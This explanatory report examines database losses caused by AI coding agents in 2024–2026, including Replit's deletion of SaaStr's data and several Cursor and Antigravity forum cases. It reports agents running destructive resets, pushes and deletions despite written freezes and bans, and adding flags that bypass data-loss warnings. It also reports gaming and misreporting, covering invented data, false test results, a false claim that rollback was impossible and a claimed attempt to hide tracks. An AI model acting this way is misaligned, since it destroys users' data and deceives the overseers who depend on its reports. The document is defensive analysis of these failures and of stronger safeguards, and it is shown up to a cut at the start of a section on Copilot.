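# User-reported data loss from database resets and drops run by AI coding agents, 2024–2026

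## Resets, drops and how a coding agent comes to run them

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code and runs commands on a user's behalf. Earlier coding assistants suggested text in an editor or a chat window, and a person decided what to run. The first big products began running commands within about six months of each other. Replit, whose customers build and host software in a browser, launched Replit Agent in September 2024. The code editor Cursor let its agent use the command line from November 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that works in a terminal, as a research preview in February 2025. Google's Antigravity followed in November 2025. Users of all four have reported that an agent emptied or deleted a database they needed.

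Most of the public evidence about these losses comes from the people who suffered them. The commands involved are ordinary developer commands, most of them older than any coding agent, and their makers document what they do. It is therefore much easier to establish how the commands delete data than to establish the details of any one report.

### Schemas, migrations and connection strings

A relational database keeps data in tables, a bit like a set of linked spreadsheets. Its schema is the structure of those tables, including their columns and the links between them. An application's code expects a particular schema, so a developer who adds a field to a sign-up form usually has to add a column to the database as well. The orderly way to do this is with a migration, a recorded change to the schema that a tool applies by running a file of commands in order. The *Database* chapter of the manual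 for Laravel, a popular PHP framework, compares migrations to version control. The comparison is limited because migration files normally record the structure but not the rows that users have added. A tool can use them to rebuild every table, but the tables will be empty.

Schema drift is a mismatch between the database as it is and the database that the recorded migrations would produce. In Prisma's *Troubleshooting*, part of the manual for a database toolkit that many JavaScript and TypeScript projects use, the cause is a change that somebody made without a migration, by hand or with a quick-sync command. (Prisma detects drift by replaying the migrations in a shadow database, a disposable second database that it wipes on each run, and a wrong address in that setting erases real data.)

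A command finds its database through a connection string, which includes an address and a password. The database toolkit Drizzle gives the pattern as `postgresql://user:password@host:port/dbname`. Projects often keep the string in a file named `.env`. The string may point to a development database, which programmers use while building software, or to the production database, the live one that holds real users' data. The host `localhost` means the machine running the command, while an address at a hosting company could belong to either a development or a production database.

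### What each command leaves behind

Suppose a small shop keeps its customers in this table:

| id | name | phone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moreau | 555-0101 |
| 2 | Okafor | 555-0102 |
| 3 | Lind | 555-0103 |

| Command | What remains | Undo without a backup? |
|---|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 2` | Moreau and Lind | Only before the commit |
| `DELETE FROM customers` | The table, with no rows | Only before the commit |
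| `TRUNCATE customers` | The table, with no rows | PostgreSQL: only before the commit. MySQL: no |
| `DROP TABLE customers` | No table | PostgreSQL: only before the commit. MySQL: no |
| Reset | Every table in the database, all without the shop's data | No |
| Schema push with Prisma, after the code renames `phone` to `mobile` | Three customers with a blank `mobile` column | The column, yes; the phone numbers, no |

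A database change becomes final when it is committed. An administrator can open a transaction, run a command, check the result and roll it back. By default, though, PostgreSQL runs each statement in its own transaction and commits it as soon as it succeeds, according to *BEGIN*, so a completed `DROP` can't be rolled back unless someone opened a transaction first. In MySQL, dropping a table or database is final even inside a transaction, according to *Statements That Cannot Be Rolled Back*, and `TRUNCATE TABLE` also commits automatically.

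Truncating a table has the same effect as a `DELETE` with no condition, but it is faster because the database doesn't scan the rows. If the shop has an `orders` table that refers to `customers`, PostgreSQL won't truncate `customers` alone. Adding `CASCADE` allows the command to run, but empties `orders` too. PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* warns users to be very careful with this option.

A reset combines these steps. According to Prisma's *reset*, the command drops the database if it can, creates a new one with the same name and applies all the migrations. Prisma restricts it to development, where it does little harm because the rows are test data that a seed script can restore.

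A schema push skips migrations. Drizzle's version compares the schema in the code with the schema in the database and applies the differences. By default it manages every table, so a table that exists in the database but not in the code counts as a difference. The loss is less obvious when a column is renamed. In the example, Prisma's push finds an extra column, `phone`, and a missing one, and removing `phone` deletes the numbers stored in it. Prisma's *Prototyping your schema* recommends using a migration for a rename and keeping push for local experiments. Drizzle, by contrast, reports that dozens of teams and solo developers use push as their main method in production. An agent that runs a push against a live database is therefore not always violating accepted practice.

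### The commands that recur

The next table is based on the manuals above, Prisma's *push*, Ruby on Rails' *Active Record Migrations*, the command reference for the web framework Meteor, and Laravel News' *Refresh Your Laravel Database Without Dropping Every Table*.

| Command | Purpose | What it erases | Safeguard, and how to skip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prisma migrate reset` | Start a development database afresh | Everything | A confirmation prompt; `--force` skips it |
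| `prisma db push` | Try out schema changes without migrations | Whatever no longer fits; everything with `--force-reset` | An error when it expects data loss; `--accept-data-loss` overrides it |
| `drizzle-kit push --force` | Apply the code's schema directly | Whatever no longer fits | `--force` accepts all data-loss statements in advance |
| `php artisan migrate:fresh` (Laravel) | Rebuild from migrations during development | Every table | A prompt in production; `--force` skips it |
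| `rails db:drop` | Remove a database; also the first half of `db:reset` | The whole database | A refusal in production; an environment variable disables it |
| `meteor reset` | Return a local project to a fresh state | The local cache; with `--db`, the local database too | Requires the developer to stop the running app first |

A plain `meteor reset` used to wipe the local database. In the forum thread *Ran Meteor Reset by accident*, a user named Tom asked how to reconstruct a database after running the command, and another user answered that the data was gone. The command now clears only the cache unless the developer adds `--db`.

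According to Laravel, the framework asks for confirmation before running destructive migrations in production. It recognises production by a label in the project's settings, and a project on a laptop is usually labelled "local". If that project's connection string leads to the live database, no prompt appears.

### From a request to a loss

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to add a loyalty-points field. The agent edits the schema in the code and runs `prisma migrate dev`, which writes a migration and applies it. Months earlier, somebody had changed the database with a push, so the migration history no longer matches the database. Prisma reports this drift and prints "We need to reset the PostgreSQL database" with the database's name and address. Prisma's manual suggests that a developer who wants to keep the earlier change first copy the database's current structure into the code, but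 that route also ends with a prompt to reset.

The agent now has an unfinished task and an error that a reset would clear. It runs the reset, or tries a push with a force flag, which skips the command's warning or confirmation. The command takes the connection string from the project's settings. If that string points to the production database, the shop loses its customer records.

The wording of the error makes this more likely. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) notes that when a warning blocks a command running without a person at the keyboard, the error text often includes the flag that bypasses it, such as "Use the --accept-data-loss flag to ignore the data loss warnings". An agent trying to make the command succeed will tend to add the flag. Madden concludes that these are failures of the database tools more than of the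 agents. The post promotes Prisma 8, which has no reset command, so Prisma benefits from this argument. But Madden also concedes that older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever they met a state they couldn't manage, and that people deleted their databases as a result.

At least one person has reported taking this same path. Bila (2025), in *URGENT*, a plea for help on Prisma's Discord server, described running a routine migration on 29 June 2025, getting drift warnings, and going ahead with the suggested reset on a production database. The reset erased more than 180 research protocols, and there was no local backup. The report rests on Bila's word alone and mentions no agent. When an agent runs the migration, the warning may scroll past without anyone reading it.

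Prisma has since made resets harder to run. According to Madden, version 6.5 stopped offering them (though the manual for version 7 still describes the prompt), and version 6.15 began refusing the most destructive commands when it detects an agent. The agent is then supposed to explain the danger, find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask for the user's explicit consent. Once the user consents, the agent records this in an environment variable and runs the command again. Because the agent sets the variable itself, the record is reliable only if the agent actually obtained consent.

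### Approval, auto-run and written instructions

The agent's software may ask the user for approval before running any of these commands. Auto-run is a setting that lets an agent run commands without asking the user to approve each one. Its name and details differ by product and have changed often.

Cursor's *Run Modes* lists three ways to handle an agent's commands as of November 2026. Allowlist lets commands on the user's list run without approval, while Run Everything lets all commands do so. Auto-review, the recommended default since 29 May 2026, runs listed commands immediately and puts others in a sandbox, a restricted environment with most network access blocked. Commands that can't run there go to a classifier, a small AI model that decides whether to allow them. A command for a remote database needs network access, so it would normally go to the classifier unless the user had listed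 it. Cursor's forum announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, called the feature "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

Auto-review and its classifier were new in May 2026, but Cursor already had versions of the other settings. The forum thread *'Composer 2 Fast' prompting to approve most, if not all* lists the choices in Cursor 2.0 as Ask Every Time, Run in Sandbox and Run Everything, which replaced an earlier allowlist setting. Cursor has a separate protection against automatic file deletion, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a `DROP` that reaches a database over the network, because that command deletes no file in the project.

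Claude Code has a similar range of modes, from Manual, which asks before most commands, to `bypassPermissions`, which skips the prompts. Users can switch between modes mid-session with a keystroke, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a middle option as a research preview, which uses a classifier much as Cursor does.

Asking the user for approval is a weaker check than it looks because the prompt shows a command such as `npx prisma migrate reset --force`, which doesn't include the database's address. A user who believes the project is connected to a test database has no reason to refuse.

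Many users instead rely on a written instruction never to touch production, placed in the prompt or in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Anthropic says Claude Code treats its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, as "context, not enforced configuration". An instruction affects which commands the model is likely to produce, but it can't block a forbidden command that the model produces anyway. To block an action outright, Anthropic advises using a hook, a script that runs before the agent's tool call and can stop it. Permission rules also take effect later than instructions, when the Claude Code program enforces them regardless of what the model has generated. According to Anthropic, a rule that denies a command applies in every mode, including `bypassPermissions`.

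Even an enforced rule covers only the actions it describes. A rule that blocks `prisma migrate reset` may still allow a short script that sends `DROP TABLE` to the same database. The firmest limit is the set of privileges the database gives each account. In PostgreSQL, for instance, an account can't truncate a table without the privilege to do so. An agent that connects through a read-only account can't empty the table by any method, but it also can't run the migration its user asked for.

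### Kinds of backup

Once a change has committed, recovery depends on a copy. The simplest is a snapshot, the state of the database at one moment, which a scheduled job might take every night. Database manuals distinguish snapshots of the disk from dumps, which export the contents to a file, but neither includes later changes. The blog post *PostgreSQL Point-in-Time Recovery with pgBackRest* explains that if the last dump is six hours old when somebody deletes a table, six hours of data are gone.

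Point-in-time recovery closes most of that gap. PostgreSQL writes every change to a log before anything else. An administrator who keeps a full base copy and a continuous archive of that log can restore the copy and replay the changes up to a chosen moment. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* gives the example of a table that someone drops at 5:15 on a Tuesday evening and misses only at noon on Wednesday; the administrator restores to 5:14. But somebody must have set up the archive beforehand, and the method restores the entire database server, not just one table. The shop would get its customer records back but lose Wednesday morning's orders unless somebody saved those separately.

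A replica, a second server that continuously copies the first, protects against a broken machine but not against a `DROP`, which it copies like any other change. For this reason, *Point-in-Time Recovery*, from the makers of the PostgreSQL distribution Pigsty, says that replication is not backup. Some cheap hosting has no backups at all. Meteor, for example, warns that its free shared database service provides neither backups nor a way to restore data.

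A backup's location matters as much as its type. Hosting companies often keep snapshots in the same account as the database, so a credential that can delete the database may also be able to delete the snapshots. A copy kept with another provider, or under a password the agent never sees, survives that deletion.

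## Replit's agent and the SaaStr database, July 2025

The best-known report of an agent deleting a database comes from Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025, Lemkin spent nine days vibe coding an app on Replit, describing what he wanted in ordinary language while Replit Agent wrote the code. He posted about it on X as he went, with screenshots of the agent's messages.

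Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent deleted production data. Much of the rest is less certain because, as The Stack pointed out, Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Some of the story depends on his word, and some on text the agent generated afterwards.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By 13 July (day 4) | The agent puts invented people and reports into the app | Lemkin's posts |
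| 17 July (day 8) | More invented data, and false reports about tests | Lemkin's posts |
| By 18 July (day 9) | The agent deletes the production records | Lemkin's posts, the agent's messages, Masad's confirmation |
| 18 July | The agent tells Lemkin that a rollback is impossible | Lemkin's posts, Replit's later explanation |
| 19 July | A rollback restores the data | Lemkin's posts, Replit's confirmation |

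### Invented data and false test reports

Lemkin wanted "a commercial grade app", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The app was to be a front end for a database of business contacts. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Replit hosted both the app and its database.

By day four, well before the deletion, the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs, according to Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*. It had also generated fake reports, built a fake algorithm that made the app seem to work, and begun to overwrite the real database with fake entries. If so, some of the records later deleted may already have been false.

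On day eight Lemkin wrote that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and that it had misreported the results of a unit test, an automatic check on a small piece of code. He had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's team, then complained that it was full of half-truths. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places the letter on day eight, so it was probably about the invented data and not the lost database.

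Most of the agent's fabrications came before the deletion, some of them five days before, so those fabrications can't have been an attempt to hide it. Press accounts often combine the two. SFist, for instance, reported that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the loss. That version has some basis, because at least one false test report may have come after the deletion. In his post of 18 July, Lemkin wrote that the agent had hidden the deletion and "lied again in our unit tests".

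### The freeze and the command

By then Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze". Software teams use a code freeze to stop changes temporarily, usually before a release, and they can enforce it by locking the code. Lemkin's freeze consisted of instructions. The file `replit.md` contained the rule "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports eleven further warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr, Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The rule in `replit.md`, like one in Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, therefore couldn't block a command.

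Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July. He wrote that he had noticed it when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* transcribes the screenshots, in which the agent gives the command as `npm run db:push`. This runs a script that the project defines under the name `db:push`. The script was almost certainly a schema push with Drizzle, because the agent's message later mentions Drizzle's output.

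Sources give slightly different figures for the size of the loss. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's figure of "1,206 executives and 1,196+ companies", and SaaStr gives the same numbers. Fortune rounds them to more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The similarity is weak corroboration, since all three reports could be based on the same message from the agent, though SaaStr owned the data and could have noticed a wrong number.

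More importantly, the agent's account doesn't explain how the command could have deleted the data. The agent said it ran the push after seeing that the database appeared empty, and that it thought the push was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". But if Drizzle found no differences between the code's schema and the database's, the push had nothing to apply and should have deleted nothing. And if the tables were already empty, something else had emptied them. The agent had suggested as much in an earlier message, saying that the system had worked when Lemkin last logged in and that something since then had "cleared the data".

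There are several possible explanations for this, and the screenshots don't show which is right. An earlier command may have wiped the records, and the push may have been a failed attempt to repair the damage. The agent may have run more than one push and mixed up their outputs, or its description of what it saw may be wrong. Another message has Lemkin objecting at once ("You didn't even ask"), as though he were watching the command run, while Fast Company magazine describes him returning to the project to find the records gone. Both accounts could be true if the deletion came first and he saw a later push.

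Masad said on 20 July that the "agent in development deleted data from the production database". This is good evidence that the agent was responsible and that a development session could reach live data. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reported that Masad also promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened. He didn't identify the command in his 20 July statement or in his posts as quoted by the press.

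### The rollback that worked

Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back. It replied that rollback didn't cover databases and "that it had destroyed all database versions", according to Lemkin, quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*. He wrote that he would never trust Replit again. The next day he reported that the rollback had worked after all.

Replit had offered this rollback feature for two months. Its changelog entry *May 16, 2025* announced "time travel" through a project's history as a way to recover from missteps. Five days later, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), written for Neon, which then hosted Replit's databases, explained how the feature worked for data. Replit could return both the code and the database to any checkpoint the user or the agent had created. Neon kept a history of every change, typically for up to seven days. To roll back, Replit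 asked Neon for a branch, a copy of the database as it stood at the checkpoint, and replaced the current database with it. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, stated that a rollback undoes "any database changes".

The agent's claim that it had destroyed all the database versions was false. A push sends SQL to the current database, but Neon stores the history separately, where ordinary SQL can't delete it. The command could not have destroyed all the versions even if it had dropped every table.

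Masad said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", and Replit later called its claim that the deletion could not be undone a hallucination, meaning a plausible but unfounded statement. This seems the most likely explanation. On an ordinary PostgreSQL server, nobody can undo a committed deletion without a backup, and a model without information about Replit's checkpoints would tend to give that answer. There is no evidence that the agent had the correct information, which it would have needed in order to lie, though Lemkin called the claim a lie and SaaStr filed it under "AI Deception and Hallucination".

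The agent's false answer about recovery could have done more damage. Neon's history expired after about a week, so a user who believed the agent and started rebuilding could have lost the only good copy. The engineer Jack Vanlightly noted that the agent first broke something and then gave bad advice about fixing it, which Lemkin luckily ignored.

Several journalists also believed that the data could not be recovered. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* said that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Analytics India Magazine reported that "the AI's own logs" confirmed an irreversible deletion. The supposed logs were chat messages that the agent wrote when Lemkin questioned it.

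### What the confession can prove

The agent's messages are the most quoted part of the case. It wrote that it had "panicked", made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and violated Lemkin's trust. When Lemkin asked it to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100.

A language model generates a reply from the text in front of it. For a coding agent this normally includes the conversation, the standing instructions and the output of recent commands. The model can copy from that text, so when it names `npm run db:push` or quotes `replit.md`, it may well be reading them off the record. It has no similar record of the computation that produced the earlier command. "I panicked" is an explanation composed after the fact, and it reads like one that a person might give because the model learned from text that people wrote. Torsten Volk, an analyst whom TechTarget interviewed, made the general point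 that a model "just predicts what 'sounds right'". (Some models write out their reasoning before they act. A saved copy of that text would be better evidence about the motive, though still not proof of it.)

Lemkin's questions also shaped the answers. He asked the agent whether it had deleted "our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze", and the agent agreed and listed its offences under the same headings. Models often accept the premise of such an accusation. The agent had first suggested that some unknown event had cleared the data, and it confessed fully only after Lemkin pressed it. It might have discovered the truth in the meantime, or it might just have followed Lemkin's lead.

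Some of the claims in the agent's confession can be checked, and not all of them were true. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Its claim to have destroyed every version of the database was false. Its claim to have "destroyed months of work" was very probably false too, because the app was nine days old. It might have been true of the contact list if SaaStr had spent months compiling it, but nothing in Lemkin's posts as the press reported them suggests that. 80 Level repeated the claim in its headline.

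The confession is therefore a reasonable lead on which command ran, but poor evidence of why it ran or what it did. A timestamped log of the agent's commands and the SQL each one sent would be better evidence, because an investigator could compare the times with the moment the rows disappeared. Replit probably could have made this comparison during the week in which Neon still held the history.

### What Replit changed

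Masad contacted Lemkin on the morning of Friday 18 July and posted a public response two days later. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and something that "should never be possible", and offered a refund. He also listed fixes, some under way and some planned: separate databases for development and production, staging environments, agent access to Replit's documentation, and a mode that would let users plan without the agent changing any code. Lemkin replied, "Mega improvements - love it!"

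The separation of databases mattered most. Until then, Replit's apps had used "a single database for both development and live customer data", according to the company's announcement, as reproduced by PulseAugur. The separation started as a beta for new apps, according to Plushcap's summary of the announcement, *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*. Replit said that it would move existing apps later. It also released the planning mode, which it called Plan Mode. SaaStr doubted that this was a real freeze, and that seems right, since the protection lasts only while the user stays in the mode.

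According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database. In the workspace, the connection string points to the development database, and the agent reads live data through a read-only replica. This is a much stronger barrier than `replit.md` was.

The agent's changes can still reach production when the user publishes the app. If the agent has added or deleted columns or tables in the development database, Replit uses Drizzle's tools to make the same structural changes to the live one. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy of production, and waits for approval. Renamed columns need particular care. If the shop's owner from the earlier example let the agent rename `phone` to `mobile` and then didn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit would drop the phone numbers. The approval step does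 offer protection, but many of Replit's customers chose the product because they don't know how to read a migration.

The restriction applies only to the database that Replit manages. According to the documentation, an app may use a different one if the user has stored another connection string in the project's settings, and the agent can check those settings. Some older apps remained exposed for longer. When a user copied an app under the previous system, the copy kept the original's connection string, so both apps and their published versions shared one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

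The rollback button that recovered Lemkin's data has also changed, and the only database it now restores is the development one. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that a checkpoint rollback never affects production, which has its own point-in-time recovery, on by default with a seven-day window. A user who remembers the 2025 incident and presses the rollback button after losing live data will recover the code but not the data.

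Reports of lost data continued on Replit's forum. In the undated thread *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a user wrote that the agent had deleted a customer's database twice, the second time after being told never to do it again. Support hadn't resolved the ticket within 24 hours, and the user feared that the recovery window would close. One person who replied suspected that the app was serving customers from its development database, which the agent can still change. In another undated thread, *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, the agent told a user that a migration had apparently emptied every table. This user had copies elsewhere and didn't particularly blame Replit, but asked whether safeguards were supposed to prevent this by now. Both reports rely on the users' word, and the second also relies on the agent's message. Neither establishes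 that an agent got past the separation between development and production databases.

### The dispute over blame

The Stack called the affair "a social media storm in a vibe-coded teacup" and considered "production" too grand a word for a pet project Lemkin had thrown together to test the product. It also criticized him for relying on a model's answer about rollback that contradicted the documentation. Fast Company, which interviewed Masad, was milder. The opening of its article, reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, described the episode as "not a catastrophic software failure" and warned that vibe coders might misunderstand what agents can do.

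By his own account, Lemkin had also seen the agent invent data for days and ignore instructions. He kept using it on records he cared about, and his main protection was to give it more instructions. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that organisations should never rely on AI guardrails alone and should apply the controls professional developers already use.

But on Replit in July 2025, the most important of those controls, keeping the preview and the live app on separate databases, was hard to apply. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" and answered that it had never imagined the two would share a database, which was Replit's default. Even someone who knew the risk would have had trouble avoiding it. In the undated forum thread *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data*, a user asked how to keep the two apart and was told that Replit didn't directly allow it.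 The suggested workarounds were to divide one database into separate areas or to look into renting a second one from Neon. Most of the people to whom Replit was then advertising itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" could have done neither.

Replit carries more of the blame for the deletion, and Masad came close to conceding this. A separate production database would have protected the records regardless of what Lemkin typed or which command the agent ran. Lemkin's critics have a better argument about the following day, when the product already included a documented remedy. But he had asked Replit's own agent about a Replit feature, as a customer naturally would, and it gave him the wrong answer. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. By 22 July he was using Replit again, partly because he already knew how it worked.

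## Reports on the forums of Cursor, Google and GitHub

Lemkin had an audience on X, and Replit's chief executive answered him publicly within days. Most people who lose a database to an agent post on the product's forum and get a few replies from other users or support staff. Cursor's forum has the most detailed of these reports, partly because Cursor asks users to post bugs there. Its bug form has fields for the software version, the model and a request ID, which staff can use to look up the conversation unless the user's privacy setting hides it. These details help date a thread, but the account of what happened to the database still depends on the user's word or the agent's messages.

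### Database files that Git had never stored

*Agent deleted databases will'y-nilly*, undated but from about the spring of 2025, is probably the earliest Cursor thread about a lost database. The user kept data in database files on their own machine, along with an SQL script that created the tables. The agent found that the script and the existing database no longer matched, and deleted the databases. The user gives the command, perhaps loosely, as `rm *db`, which removes every file in the folder whose name ends in "db". The rest of the code had changed since the user wrote the script, so the script could no longer rebuild even the empty tables. The user didn't mention what they had asked for, which model they used or whether they recovered anything. Someone who replied guessed that the model was Claude 3.7, which they considered prone to doing things nobody had requested.

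Another reply said that Git, a version control system, could restore deleted files if the user committed changes regularly. Each commit stores a copy of the files Git is tracking. But the user had listed the database files in `.gitignore`, which tells Git not to track them, so Git had no earlier version to restore. The `rm` command doesn't put files in the desktop's recycle bin either.

It makes sense to keep a database out of Git, because the file changes whenever the app runs and may hold customer details that not everyone with access to the code should see. But this means the files Git leaves out are often the hardest to replace. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a 2026 thread, an agent deleted a folder of personal notes and then tried to recover it by downloading the project again with `git clone`, which didn't restore the ignored files. The user in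 *Cursor Deleted my D Drive* lost over 350 GB and spent more than 15 hours on recovery, but couldn't get back 19 days of work that was outside any repository or ignored by Git.

The owner of the database files had also listed them in `.cursorignore`, which is supposed to keep files out of the agent's view. This did not protect them, because a command like `rm *db` deletes matching files whether or not the agent has read them. One reply suggested Local History, an extension that saves old versions of files. It might not have helped, since such extensions typically copy a file when someone saves it in the editor, and an app writes to its database directly. A scheduled copy to another disk would have been more reliable.

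### A reset for a fault in the code

The user Per_Swede posted *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB* in late July or the first half of August 2025. Per_Swede's app was failing to save users' boat preferences and returned a 409 error, which a web server sends when a request conflicts with data already on the server, so Per_Swede showed the agent the log. According to the agent's later explanation, it read the migration that had created the preferences table and found a link to a table called `brands`. It expected the name `boat_brands`, concluded that the migration was wrong, and reset the database to run a corrected version. But the `brands` table existed, and the original migration was correct.

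The reset would have been a mistake even if the agent had been right about the link, because a new migration can change a link between tables without deleting any rows.

Per_Swede and the agent both said that the real fault was in the code. The agent's revised theory, which it qualified with "likely" and "probably", was that the app had passed ordinary strings to columns that expected UUIDs, a standard type of long identifier. This theory may also be wrong, because a badly formed identifier more often produces a 400 error, while a 409 suggests a duplicate row or a reference to a missing one.

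The thread doesn't include the reset command or its output. The best evidence for the agent's account is that it names a migration file, which Per_Swede could open and check. The agent's explanation of its motives is much weaker because, like that of Replit's agent, it came in response to an accusation. When Per_Swede objected that the state of the tables was beside the point, the agent agreed and added that it had "assumed data was disposable".

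This was the second time an agent had wiped Per_Swede's database, despite standing instructions not to do such things. Per_Swede didn't mention a backup, and nobody answered a question about which model was involved.

A forum member named sanjeed5 replied that this happens with all AI coding tools and that no number of rules would stop it. sanjeed5 recommended using test databases, making frequent backups, and giving the agent a database account that can't destroy anything. Someone else suggested separate databases for the developer and the agent, each with its own `.env` file. Separate databases are a better safeguard than another rule, since a reset would destroy only the agent's copy. However, the developer's connection string must be kept away from the agent, which can usually read other files in the project.

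Another Cursor user, kutu95, had a similar problem that summer, described in *Cursor repeatedly tries to reset my database*. The user had connected Cursor to Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, to avoid copying SQL back and forth by hand. The agent then ran `supabase db reset` without asking, twice according to the first post and "several times" according to a later one. It had written itself a rule, in a file called `CRITICAL_RULES.md`, never to suggest a reset.

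kutu95's report is weaker evidence against written rules than it seems, because kutu95 didn't know how to create a Cursor rule. Cursor loads its own rule files into each conversation, but an ordinary document has an effect only if the agent opens it. One reply explained how to create a rule and set it to always apply. The next recommended adding the reason for the ban, watching the SQL and keeping a backup.

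### `meteor reset` against a written ban

*Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, posted in late September 2025 or soon after, involved much clearer instructions, given to Claude Sonnet 4. The user asked for a smoke test, a quick check after a change, to find out whether a dashboard was showing merchants' settled transactions rather than estimates. The agent was to print the figures for eight date ranges and check one merchant's record in particular. The prompt included "READ-ONLY" and allowed new code only if the agent needed a single line to observe something.

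The agent ran `meteor reset` and erased the local database, including the record it was supposed to check. It then offered to finish the test by reading the code. In its apology, it mentioned "MongoDB issues" (MongoDB is Meteor's database), so it was probably trying to fix a database that wouldn't respond. The prompt names Meteor 2.16, an old version in which `meteor reset` without options presumably still wiped the data.

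In the apology, the agent quoted a rule against "destructive ops" that named `meteor reset`, and a similar note from Cursor's memory feature. The rule isn't in the prompt the user posted, so it may have come from other instructions. But the user confirmed there had been a ban, and an agent that can quote a rule almost certainly has it in the text it is working from. Of the Cursor reports, this is the best evidence that an agent can run a command even when a written rule forbids it by name.

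The reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, recommended a global rule to "NEVER run destructive database operations" without explicit confirmation, which was roughly what the user had just tried. It also suggested pointing the agent at specific files and dividing the task into smaller steps. The user had supplied a request ID, which might have let Cursor confirm the sequence of commands, but nobody reported doing so in the thread. The user, who had a backup from a few weeks earlier, called the data recoverable.

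In *Database recovery and best practices*, posted on Supabase's Discord server around September 2025, BrightMind2024 reported that Cursor had deleted a Supabase database and that the user had restored it from a backup. The post doesn't specify the command or the model.

Agents can delete backups too. In *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, posted on 25 December 2025, IAmX (2025) reported asking Cursor whether there were any changes "that are not needed and can be deleted now". The agent treated the question as permission and deleted a 16 MB database dump from October. Cursor was choosing the model automatically. IAmX had set it to run only listed commands without approval, and none of them related to removing files. But the agent deleted the dump without using the terminal, so the list didn't apply. Cursor replied that a separate setting stops the agent from deleting files,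 which would probably have prevented this deletion.

### An admin password and an empty database

*Critical Bug Report*, posted on Google's developer forum by early April 2026, describes the loss of a database while the user guitarfire was using Antigravity with the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user wanted to fix a problem with admin access to an app in beta testing. The agent tried to connect to the app's Supabase database and failed. The user stopped the command, looked at the database and found it empty. When asked, the agent said it had tried to reset the admin password and had inadvertently deleted all the tables and data.

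The post doesn't include the command, and the agent's explanation leaves much unexplained, because changing a password normally alters one stored value and doesn't affect other tables. The agent might have run a database reset, or a setup script that drops old tables before creating new ones. To delete anything, it must have connected successfully at some point. If the command was a reset, stopping it halfway could have left the old tables deleted and the new ones not yet created. The agent's command history or the database's logs might have shown what happened, but guitarfire posted neither. The post is good evidence that the user found an empty database after an Antigravity session, but poor evidence of how it became empty.

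The app had only a few active clients, and guitarfire began recovering their information by hand, which suggests there was no usable backup. Another user replied that the real bug was giving an AI enough access to drop things. Guitarfire admitted to not watching closely at the time.

In its reply, Google apologised, said it had "escalated the issue to our internal teams", and recommended filing a report through Antigravity's feedback button. It did not ask about the command or the settings. Google gave Saw_Moe the same reply, apart from the greeting, in the thread *Claude deleted my one week work!* after an agent deleted a web app's source code.

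The same text appears under Winifred's post *A Severe Warning to Developers* (2026). Winifred had spent a month building a trading system with Gemini 3.1 Pro and said the agent was in a read-only planning mode when it ran `docker compose down -v`. Docker runs programs in isolated containers and can keep their data in separate stores called volumes. The `down` command alone removes the containers and would have left the database intact, but `-v` makes it remove the volumes as well.

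Winifred posted an incident report written by the model, which lists the lost volumes and quotes the reminder it violated, which forbade "ANY file edits, modifications, or system changes". Winifred called the breach a privilege escalation. But if the planning mode consisted only of that reminder, the agent already had the access it needed and ran a command it had been told not to run. Winifred also believed that the agent deleted the data to cover up earlier errors. The evidence is the model's own statement that it had tried to hide its tracks by undoing file changes, but a model's account of its motives is as unreliable here as it was in Lemkin's case.

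It isn't clear how much Winifred recovered. Off-site backups preserved 80% of "the project", and Anthropic's Claude Code rebuilt the remaining database logic in an hour. Logic is code, however, and Winifred elsewhere described the erased data as impossible to recover. The post never names the program that ran the model, so Google may have been wrong to treat this as an Antigravity problem. (Antigravity did play a part in another user's loss of about 800,000 records, which began with a Prisma push.)

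### Copilot's short record

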